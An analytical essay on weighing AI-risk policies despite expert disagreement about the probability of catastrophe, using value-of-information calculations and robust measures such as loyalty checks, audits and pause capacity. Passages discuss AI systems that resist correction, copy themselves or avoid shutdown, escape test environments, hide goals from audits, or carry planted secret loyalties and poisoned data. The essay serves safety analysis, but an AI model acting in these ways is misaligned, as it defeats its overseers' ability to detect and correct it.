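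Survey data suggest that beliefs can be loosely linked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that someone could always switch them off. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

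Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a low bar. If half the experts held each belief and the correlation were exactly 0.25, 37.5% of the experts would hold only one of the two. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% held this mix of views.

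The clusters may not hold for AI experts in general, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The institute's two groups are even weaker evidence that people naturally fall into camps, because the researchers deliberately recruited participants who strongly disagreed.

Bundles can also make disagreements harder to settle. Field writes that online debate about AI risk has become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". If a person's view of how fast AI will improve marks her as part of a camp, she may hesitate to change it, even when the evidence has little bearing on the camp's other views.

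*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives a reason to keep the individual assumptions visible. It finds that debates about existential risk are mainly about causes and predictions, not about which outcomes are desirable. In one example, the dispute is over whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops. Countermeasures usually follow new dangers, and part of the dispute is whether that pattern applies to a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Two people could agree on that point and still disagree about how fast AI will improve.

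An analyst can reduce these problems by including the mixed cases. In the table below, which uses illustrative numbers, the difficulty of alignment sets $a$ (5% if hard, 50% if easy) and the speed of progress sets $b$ (6 points if fast, 0.5 if slow). The probability of misalignment is 40% if alignment is hard and progress is fast, 20% if hard and slow, 10% if easy and fast, and 3% if easy and slow.

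| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | −1.0% | +0.75% |
| Easy alignment | +2.0% | +1.25% |

The policy loses only if alignment is hard and progress is fast. Debating the two original bundles would make the policy look like a choice between worldviews, even though the policy also helps in both mixed cases.

### Sampling the inputs together

A more complete remedy is to describe each input as a range of values, specify how the inputs go together, and draw thousands of combinations from the resulting joint distribution. Each draw gives one result for the policy. The average is its expected benefit, and the spread shows how often it does harm. If the severity weights are fixed, the expected benefit is

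$$\big(E[a]\,E[p]+\mathrm{Cov}(a,p)\big)L_M - E[b]\,L_C,$$

where $E$ means the average and $\mathrm{Cov}(a,p)$, the covariance, is negative when a high probability of misalignment tends to go with a policy that does little about it.

For illustration, suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 3% or 40%, $a$ is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and $b$ averages 3.25 points. Only the correlation between $p$ and $a$ changes in the table.

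| Correlation between $p$ and $a$ | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% |
| −0.5 | 2.2% |
| −0.8 | 1.0% |
| −1 | 0.1% |

In the first row, a quarter of the draws combine a 40% risk with a policy that halves it, and these draws account for the whole gain. Someone who thinks a 40% risk would mean that alignment is hard should consider that combination unlikely. The last row mixes the "hard and fast" and "easy and slow" bundles equally, and the policy barely breaks even across that mixture.

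Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, note that analysts often assume inputs are independent for simplicity or convenience, or because they lack information. This assumption can distort which input appears to matter most. A common measure of an input's importance is the first-order Sobol index, the share of the variation in a result that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value. When inputs are independent, these shares and the shares due to combinations of inputs add up to 100%.

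If the two original bundles were the only possibilities, learning any one of $p$, $a$ or $b$ would reveal the other two. Each input would then explain 100% of the variation, and the shares would add up to 300%. Shapley effects, which *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends for correlated inputs, divide the variation among the inputs so that the shares always total 100%. Here each input would get a third.

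Ignoring the connections can also hide an important input. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) compares two versions of an artificial network with 15 inputs, one with links between the inputs and one without. Some inputs that mattered through their links to others had a much smaller effect without those links. The speed of AI progress could be left out of a policy analysis in the same way, because it can change $p$, $a$ and $b$ but is not in the break-even formula.

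Joint sampling needs correlations between inputs, which hardly anyone has collected. Four inputs have six pairs, each needing its own correlation, and the 24 risks in the Delphi study would have 276. Saeri and colleagues had decided against dividing the risks more finely because the survey was already so demanding for its experts. Field's correlations are only a rough substitute. They show which beliefs go together across different people, whereas a decision-maker needs to know how her own estimate of $a$ should change if $p$ turned out to be high. The two could differ greatly, given how uncertain Murphy and colleagues found individual experts to be.

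Some analysts doubt that a single joint distribution is the right tool. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die known only to have a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single number would hide how little is known.

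The same approach works for an unknown correlation. In the sampling example, the average gain lies between 0.1% and 8.5% whatever the correlation between $p$ and $a$, so the policy is worth adopting on average even without an estimate of that correlation. If the average added concentration risk were 4 points instead of 3.25, the range would be −0.25% to 8.1%. The decision would then depend on whether the policy can do little to reduce misalignment risk when that risk is high.

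## What it would be worth to narrow the estimates

A decision-maker who doesn't know which estimate is right can choose now or try to find out first. The most that finding out could be worth to her is the expected value of perfect information: the average result of choosing after she learns the truth, minus the average result of choosing now. For a policy with net benefit $V$, where rejecting the policy is worth 0, it is

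$$E[\max(V,0)]-\max(E[V],0).$$

### Which unknown to study

Suppose the probability of misalignment is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The running example's policy loses 1.1% of the future's value if the probability is 2% and gains 4.5% if it is 30%. The average is a gain of 1.7%, so she should adopt the policy. If she could learn the probability first, she would adopt it only at 30%, and her average gain would be 2.25%. Learning the probability is therefore worth 0.55% of the future's value.

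In the table's second row, she knows that the probability is 16% but not whether the policy does anything for safety. The average gain is the same, but finding out is worth more because it would save her from a larger loss. All the numbers are illustrative, and the probability is 16% except where it is the unknown.

| What is uncertain | Two equally likely values | Gain in each case | Average gain if adopted now | Value of learning first |
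|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of misalignment | 2% or 30% | −1.1% or +4.5% | 1.7% | 0.55% |
| Cut in misalignment risk | 0 or 40% | −1.5% or +4.9% | 1.7% | 0.75% |
| Added concentration risk | 0 or 6 points | +3.2% or +0.2% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Probability of misalignment | 10% or 22% | +0.5% or +2.9% | 1.7% | 0 |

In the last two rows the policy does good either way, so learning the answer cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. The result in the second row also depends on the range assumed for the policy's effect. If the policy cut the risk by either 10% or 30%, it would gain at least 0.1%, and learning its effect would also be worth nothing. Someone who can fund only one study should pick an unknown that could reverse their decision. People have published many estimates of p(doom) but hardly any of what a merger or a pause would achieve.

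Real studies also provide less than perfect information. Suppose a test tells her whether the probability is 2% or 30% and is right 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, she would still give the 30% case a one-in-five chance, and the policy would still be worth adopting, though only barely. The test is worth nothing to her because neither result would change her decision. A test that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.27%, about half as much as a perfect one.

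### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether discussion could narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

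The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe barely moved from 0.10%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk after GPT-4's recent release. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining gap.

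Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's estimates. They and the participants proposed about 250 and collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. They scored each question by how much its answer would change a person's estimate on average, as a share of the change from knowing the final outcome. The score measures changes in belief, which may be large without affecting any decision. It also uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

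The table gives the concerned group's median answers to five questions. The last column applies them to the running example, counting every AI-caused catastrophe as misalignment.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Score | Value of learning in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% | 0.06% |
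| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% | 0 |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0 | 0 |

The medians in a row come from different people, so they don't fit together exactly. Even so, a major war would raise the concerned group's estimate from 19% to 40% without changing the decision, because both figures are above the 7.5% break-even. Only the two pieces of good news could reverse the decision, and they are worth little because one is unlikely and the other would leave the estimate just below the break-even.

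No answer to these questions would reverse the median sceptic's decision. Even the most alarming event on the list, two AI-caused disasters with a rising death toll, would raise her estimate only to 1.3%. Sceptics should also think a large shift unlikely, because a person's current estimate should equal the estimate she expects, on average, to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 1.3% chance of ever reaching 7.5%.

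### Questions that would bring the sides together

The question that did the most to narrow the gap between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant whose estimate is 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen. If they don't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both think this outcome more likely, and on average the gap of 22.7 points shrinks by only about 1 point.

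That answer would not change what either of them should do about the running example's policy, but it could matter to Yael for a policy with a break-even between 19.4% and 30.5%. One example is the national AGI project with an uncertain Chinese response, which had a break-even of about 21%. For that project, the answer would be worth to her about 0.2% of the future's value.

Some answers would drive the sides further apart. Most of the concerned participants would lower their estimates sharply if the alignment researchers halved theirs, and raise them if the researchers didn't. The median sceptic would not respond in either case. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, so each side would mainly follow people it already trusts.

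One sceptic in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the gap may matter less than it seems, because a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. That is right for policies with a break-even probability below 1%, but the break-even in the running example is not that low.

### Asking better questions

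Another way to narrow disagreement is to ask better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how much each would change their minds. The researchers then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The longer-term interview questions were also more informative than the popular ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

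The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It gave 6.3% of the information a crystal ball would, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The next was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting. If a government had ordered this, it could also be a sign of concentrated power. But Tegan and colleagues considered only what it would imply for extinction, and neither study ranked questions by how much their answers would tell us about the chance of a human takeover.

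Experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with that second event as without it. A reader objected that such a warning could also frighten governments into action and so reduce the risk. One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may have doubted such a warning would prompt a useful response.

Whether an event raises or lowers people's estimates can depend on how precise the question is and how long they think about it. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about escalating AI disasters, and their median estimate of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more precise version, their median was 17%, below the 23% they gave if no such disasters happened. A government that planned its response around the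 first answer would have treated the disasters as a sign of higher risk, though the same group later considered them a sign of slightly lower risk.

### What 2025 and 2026 changed

The experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have raised their expectations of AI's impact since summer 2025, but a larger impact does not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely.

Progress in AI can surprise forecasters without, by their own account, giving them much reason to change their estimates of AI risk. Mathematics is an example. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, according to the machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion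 Tournament)*. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the risk if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic stayed at about 0.1%. The median concerned participant gave 20%, slightly less than if AI failed to solve them.

The clearest before-and-after measurement concerns misuse. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of a large outbreak fell slightly after the laboratory trial with novices. The latest survey of AI researchers is less useful here because they answered it in December 2024.

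Larger changes may come in 2030, when most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. If they do, the results could change how much weight each side's estimates get, even if nobody changes their mind.

### The price of waiting

Waiting for an answer also has a downside, as the calculations about pausing showed. Suppose waiting loses a fixed share of what the running example's policy would have gained. With the probability equally likely to be 2% or 30%, waiting is worthwhile only if that share is below 24%, since 0.55 is 24% of 2.25. A policy against a danger that may arrive within a few years could easily lose more than that.

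She could also adopt the policy now and reverse it if the probability turns out to be 2%. If reversing it removed all the added concentration risk, acting now would be at least as good as waiting. If half of that risk remained, the policy would lose 0.75% in the bad case, and waiting would be better only if the loss from delay were less than 17%. A policy can't be reversed this way if it gives a small group power that the group won't give up, which is a reason to study such a policy before adopting it.

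A government that waits to adopt a policy can still learn how likely misalignment is by testing AI systems, but it may learn what the policy achieves only by trying it. A trial at one company or in one country could show whether the policy works before the whole industry adopts it.

### An alarm for AI takeover

The research group EleutherAI proposes an early-warning system for AI takeover and has modelled what such a system would need to predict. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI systems into cooperative labour, which produces successors that are easier to oversee, and uncooperative labour, which produces successors that resist correction. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and monitors find and fix some of the misbehaviour.

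Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative pool settles at about 25% of AI labour, well above the 10% it treats as high risk. If leakage were half as large, the pool would settle just below 10%. EleutherAI says the model is less rigorous than typical academic work, and the model assumes that all AI misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which is not true today. Its results are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how likely a takeover is.

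A warning also has to come early enough. In the model's typical failure, uncooperative labour passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour starts to contribute as much as human labour does. In the fastest failures, it takes about five months. A survey that took as long to publish as the latest one of AI researchers would come out too late to warn of the danger. Retesting old models with new methods could improve the measurements by showing how much misbehaviour the original tests missed. EleutherAI found signs in Anthropic's published reports that newer tests of the same model find more misbehaviour.

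In the model, the misbehaviour that monitors can see usually rises when AI development is heading for a takeover. But every safe path looks almost the same as some dangerous one, while many dangerous paths don't look like any safe one. Seeing a lot of misbehaviour is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than seeing little is of safety, which affects who benefits from the alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm rings in half of the worlds where misalignment has a 30% probability and never in those where it has a 2% probability. Someone who gives the more dangerous worlds a 10% chance would adopt the running example's policy only if the alarm rang, so the alarm is worth 0.23% of the future's value to her. If she gave them a 50% chance, the alarm would be worth nothing to her, because silence would lower that chance only to a third, which is still high enough to justify the policy.

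EleutherAI also sees early warning as a partial substitute for central control, because anyone can share a warning, while a regulator that could halt all AI development would need a great deal of power. But companies racing each other may all read the warning and carry on, so EleutherAI recommends that companies and governments prepare to respond quickly and forcefully. If that preparation includes the power to stop every developer, it brings back some of the risk of concentrated power that early warning was meant to avoid.

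## Measures that hold across the whole range

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If such policies exist, a government could adopt them without deciding whose estimate is right.

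### The case against using the numbers

Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so their numbers are personal judgements. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

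They also doubt that track records can show whose judgement to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, a judge would need around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. This example only covers small probabilities exaggerated to 1%. A forecaster who gave 10% to events with a 0.1% chance would look wrong after about 30 such forecasts, but nobody can observe 30 chances of an AI takeover.

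Their other argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and a number that its own author can't explain is a poor reason. This counts against licences for AI developers much more than against research grants. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that even the direction of a policy's effects is often uncertain. For example, depending on how China responds, the central AGI project could raise misalignment risk instead of lowering it.

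### What a choice implies

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still either acts or doesn't, and each choice makes sense only for some probabilities. A commenter on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus suggested first working out the probabilities at which decisions would change, since people care about p(doom) mainly because it affects how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk.

A government's choices can contradict each other when considered together. Of the invented pauses described earlier, a national moratorium with a military exemption breaks even at a 20% probability of misalignment, and a worldwide halt with pervasive surveillance breaks even at 10%. Suppose a government compares each with doing nothing, then adopts the moratorium but rejects the halt. The first decision makes sense only if the probability is at least 20%, and the second only if it is at most 10%, so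 no single probability supports both. If the government wrote the numbers down, it would see that it had made a mistake or that it disputed one of the other inputs.

This reply shows that governments can't avoid probabilities, but it doesn't make the published estimates precise. A government's choice implies only a range of probabilities, and only for someone who accepts the effect sizes and severity weights. A government might also reject the halt because it could not justify the surveillance to people who doubt the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to distrust the published numbers. Their advice to reject restrictions on AI development is less convincing, because it also depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

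Aryeh Englander made a related objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, an earlier name of the newsletter. If a policy should help when the risk is negligible, he asked, shouldn't it also help when the risk is high? The two requirements together give a simple test. Suppose a measure cuts misalignment risk by a fraction $a$, misuse by $d$ points and concentration of power by $g$ points, and has other costs $k$. Its net benefit is

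$$a\,p\,L_M + d\,L_U + g\,L_C - k.$$

A measure's expected benefit changes linearly with $p$, the probability of misalignment, so a measure that does good at both 0% and 100% does good everywhere in between.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations don't hold across the whole range of estimates. They call most of their proposals, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, "no regret" policies. But they put promoting competition, including open releases, in a separate category because it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still advise governments to promote competition, but cautiously and with readiness to change course. Suppose, for illustration, that such a policy gains 0.5% of the future's value if AI stays controllable and loses 10% if it doesn't. The policy is worthwhile only if the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable is below about 4.8%.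 If readiness to change course halved the loss, the limit would rise to 9.1%.

### Six candidates

Several writers have proposed measures they expect to help in very different futures. Forethought calls two kinds of work "robustly good": preventing secret loyalties in AI systems and research into better information security. It means that both help whether there is one AGI project or several, which is a narrower claim than helping at every probability. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 forum post by a member of Apollo Research, uses the same phrase for reducing the number of groups able to steal a model.

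Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that transparency and auditing have support both from people who see AI as a normal technology and from people who don't. AI Futures Project claims that openness about AGI reduces the risks of both loss of control and concentration of power. The newest proposal is to build the means to slow AI down without yet using them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help with this (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

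The effects in the table are judgements from the arguments below, since nobody has measured them.

| Measure | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration of power | Who claims it is robust | Most plausible way it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for secret loyalties | Lower | Lower | Lower | Forethought | People rely too much on a system that passed |
| Better information security | Mixed | Lower | Mixed | Forethought, *Implications of the AI Security Gap* | Only a few insiders can study or use the strongest systems |
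| Alignment audits | Lower | Little change | Mixed | Kapoor and Narayanan, for audits in general | A plotter uses them to confirm that his systems will obey him |
| Transparency about capabilities | Probably lower | Mixed | Probably lower | AI Futures Project, Kapoor and Narayanan | Rivals speed up, or a government seizes the leading project |
| Outside auditors | Lower | Slightly lower | Lower | Kapoor and Narayanan | Auditors protect the company that pays them |
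| Means to pause | Lower | Slightly lower | Higher unless constrained | The employees who signed the July letter | Whoever controls a halt uses it against rivals |

### Looking inside the models

Checks for secret loyalties address all three risks because different attackers can use the same method. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note on attacks that corrupt a model's training data, lists a foreign power, a company employee and a misaligned AI among the possible attackers.

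Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four defences. Developers can protect the computers they train on, screen the training data, examine the finished model, and monitor it in use in case the first three fail. They call all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will produce the necessary investment.

Planted loyalties have also become harder to find since April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues described such deception as basic. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that testers miss if they can't see inside the model.

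Whether the checks reduce concentration of power depends on who runs them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the US executive branch has good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but not for one that favours the executive branch itself. Every institution now able to evaluate frontier models is part of that branch. Testers who answered to Congress or the courts would have more reason to look for a model that favours the executive.

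A weak check could also do harm by making people trust a system too much. If a check catches half of all disloyal systems, but an army deploys twice as many systems because it trusts the check, the army ends up with as many disloyal ones as before.

Alignment audits use some of the same tools to look for goals that nobody planted. A developer might train a model until it passes an audit, which could teach it to hide those goals. Audits give users little new control over a model, so they raise misuse risk less than some alignment techniques do. But they could help a would-be dictator, who has to trust his AI systems before using them in a coup. That need for trust protects society, and audits weaken the protection as they get better at revealing a system's true goals, especially if company leaders can run them in private. Publishing the results, or giving outsiders the same tools, would reduce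 this danger.

### Locking up the weights, revealing the abilities

Better information security keeps models away from terrorists and criminals, and it gives a country with a lead more time for safety work. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that it will slow research, perhaps safety research most of all. Much safety research consists of experiments on the strongest model available, and tight security would let fewer people run them, require more approvals, and allow fewer kinds of experiment. The paper still argues that companies should accept the slowdown.

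The post also argues that preventing theft isn't enough. A company can restrict what leaves its network, but training requires huge amounts of data from outside, and an attacker could use that data to corrupt a model or the system that monitors it. The post suggests that an aligned AGI might be easier to sabotage than an untrusted one, because its developers would probably put fewer controls on it.

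Security also makes exclusive access easier to defend. Suppose tight security cuts misuse risk by 1 percentage point but adds 0.5 points of concentration risk, and suppose misuse counts a tenth as much as misalignment and concentration half as much. Security then gains 0.1 weighted points and loses 0.25, so it must also cut misalignment risk by 0.15 points to break even. That is a relative cut of 1.5% for someone who puts misalignment risk at 10%, and 7.5% for someone who puts it at 2%. The larger cut is harder to achieve if security also slows safety research. If the rules let outside researchers test the models under supervision, security might add no concentration risk, and it would then be worthwhile without any cut in misalignment risk.

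AI Futures Project recommends something similar. In a 2025 essay, it estimated that a frontier ability typically exists for 3 to 9 months before it is announced, and predicted that leaders would keep AGI secret for longer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns of the same trend, in which the most capable systems are hidden from the public and policymakers.

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their internal models' test scores once the models reach certain capability levels, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, and make a public case for why their systems are safe. These measures would not give terrorists the model weights. Terrorists would learn sooner what AI can do, but so would the people defending against them.

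The main worry about transparency is that rivals will speed up when they see how far ahead a company is. If outside scrutiny cuts misalignment risk by 10%, extra racing cancels the gain once it raises the remaining risk by about 11%. AI Futures Project once shared this worry but now thinks rivals will race almost as hard as they can anyway. It adds that secrecy mostly affects people at home. The Manhattan Project, for example, kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

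One reader of the essay doubted that openness would spread power, because a government that understood what a company had built could take it over. Telling the public, Congress and the president at the same time would make a quiet takeover harder but would not rule out an open one.

### Auditors who check facts and auditors who estimate risk

Outside auditors can verify what companies claim about their systems, including claims about the measures above. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance, recommends independent auditors with deep and secure access, and discusses the risks of having companies pay their own auditors. The September 2026 agreement with the White House creates these risks because each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a lenient audit could be worse than none if it persuades a government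 to drop other checks. A common fund that paid and assigned the auditors would remove much of that incentive.

Some measures are also easier to audit than others. Auditors can establish from records and tests whether a company restricts access to its weights, or whether a model tried to escape its test environment. It would be harder for them to judge whether a company stays below a maximum level of risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) favours this approach, and gives a limit of 1% existential risk a month as an example.

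Such a limit relies on the kind of probability estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% in a year, so the rule as written would be very permissive, but its effect in practice would depend on the assessors. An assessor who thinks AI carries a 0.25% risk over a century would approve almost anything, while one who puts the risk at 50% within a few years might approve nothing. Companies would try to hire assessors with low estimates. AI Futures Project admits that the scheme would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out well.

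### Building the means to pause

The July letter calls for the ability to slow AI down if necessary. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carlsmith similarly treats the capacity for restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety and good evaluation of risk, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Someone who puts the danger at 2% can support building this capacity because it may have few downsides if nobody uses it, while someone who puts it at 30% can support it because a pause that takes years to prepare might come too late.

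The power to pause AI development can do harm even if no pause happens. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a power to block releases may expand to cover licences for developers, bans on open weights and limits on researchers' travel. The US government once investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software and tried to restrict its export. Courts and the executive eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. A president who could halt every AI developer except his own might be harder to resist than the officials who tried to restrict encryption.

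The design of a halt determines how much power it gives to one person. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for companies to stop work when a model fails certain tests, has four versions.

| Version | Who can stop a developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause under public pressure | The developer itself | The developer may refuse |
| Agreement among developers | The group | A member may leave |
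| One auditor for all participating developers | The auditor, if any model fails | The auditor becomes a single point of influence |
| Legal requirement to test and pause | The state | The state may apply the rule selectively |

The weaknesses in the last column are inferences from each design. The first two versions give the state no new power but may fail when a company most wants to continue.

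Suppose, for illustration, that the legal version cuts misalignment risk by 5% on average, allowing for the chance that nobody uses it. If it also adds 0.5 percentage points of concentration risk, and that risk counts half as much as misalignment risk, it breaks even at a misalignment probability of 5%. If a court had to approve each halt, and every halt covered the government's own projects, the added risk might fall to 0.1 points and the break-even probability to 1%. Careful design brings the legal version close to robustness, but a sceptic who puts the probability of misalignment at 0.1% should still reject it.

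### Improving whichever structure arises

Forethought tentatively opposes centralising AGI development, but it also advises improving whichever structure arises, which applies the same idea to the number of AGI projects. If there are several projects, it suggests that a central body approve the training of much more capable systems. This would also give that body some of the power that worries critics of a halt.

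Someone who follows this advice gives up whatever they could gain by influencing the choice itself. Suppose a campaign could shift the chance of the hypothetical national project by 10 percentage points, while the same effort spent on better design would gain 0.5 weighted points whichever structure arose. The project's net benefit is one fifth of the probability of misalignment, minus 3 points. Someone who puts that probability at 10% would gain 0.1 points by campaigning against the project, and someone who puts it at 50% would gain 0.7 by campaigning for it. Design work is the better use of effort for everyone whose estimate is below 40%, which includes Forethought's researchers.

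The hedge is also weaker than it looks. Forethought notes that good versions of the two outcomes probably go together, because both depend on the US government doing its job well. If the government is incompetent or wants more power for itself, improvements to both designs may fail at once. MIRI's researchers expect any group that builds superintelligence soon to lose control of it, so they would see little value in improving either design.

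### Direction and size

Of the six measures, checks for secret loyalties and outside audits that establish facts are the least likely to backfire. They may achieve little, but they seldom raise any of the three risks unless people trust them too much or the testers depend on those they test. Transparency about capabilities is probably similar, unless announcements make rivals race much harder. Information security, alignment audits and the means to pause are dependable only if well designed, because each can give more power to whoever controls it.

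Even a measure that lowers every risk costs money. If all three risks were negligible, it would be worth funding only for its other benefits, such as protecting hospitals from ordinary hackers. Kapoor and Narayanan favour screening synthetic DNA orders partly because it helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

Probabilities also matter when a government has to divide a budget. Suppose it can afford either loyalty checks or alignment audits. Loyalty checks cut misalignment risk by 2% and the risk of concentrated power by 10%, while audits cut misalignment risk by 10% and the risk of concentrated power by 2%. Suppose also that concentration of power has a probability of 10% and counts half as much as misalignment.

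| Probability of misalignment | Gain from loyalty checks | Gain from alignment audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.54 points | 0.30 points |
| 5% | 0.60 points | 0.60 points |
| 20% | 0.90 points | 2.10 points |

In this invented example, both measures help at every probability, but someone who puts the probability at 2% should buy the checks, while someone who puts it at 20% should buy the audits.
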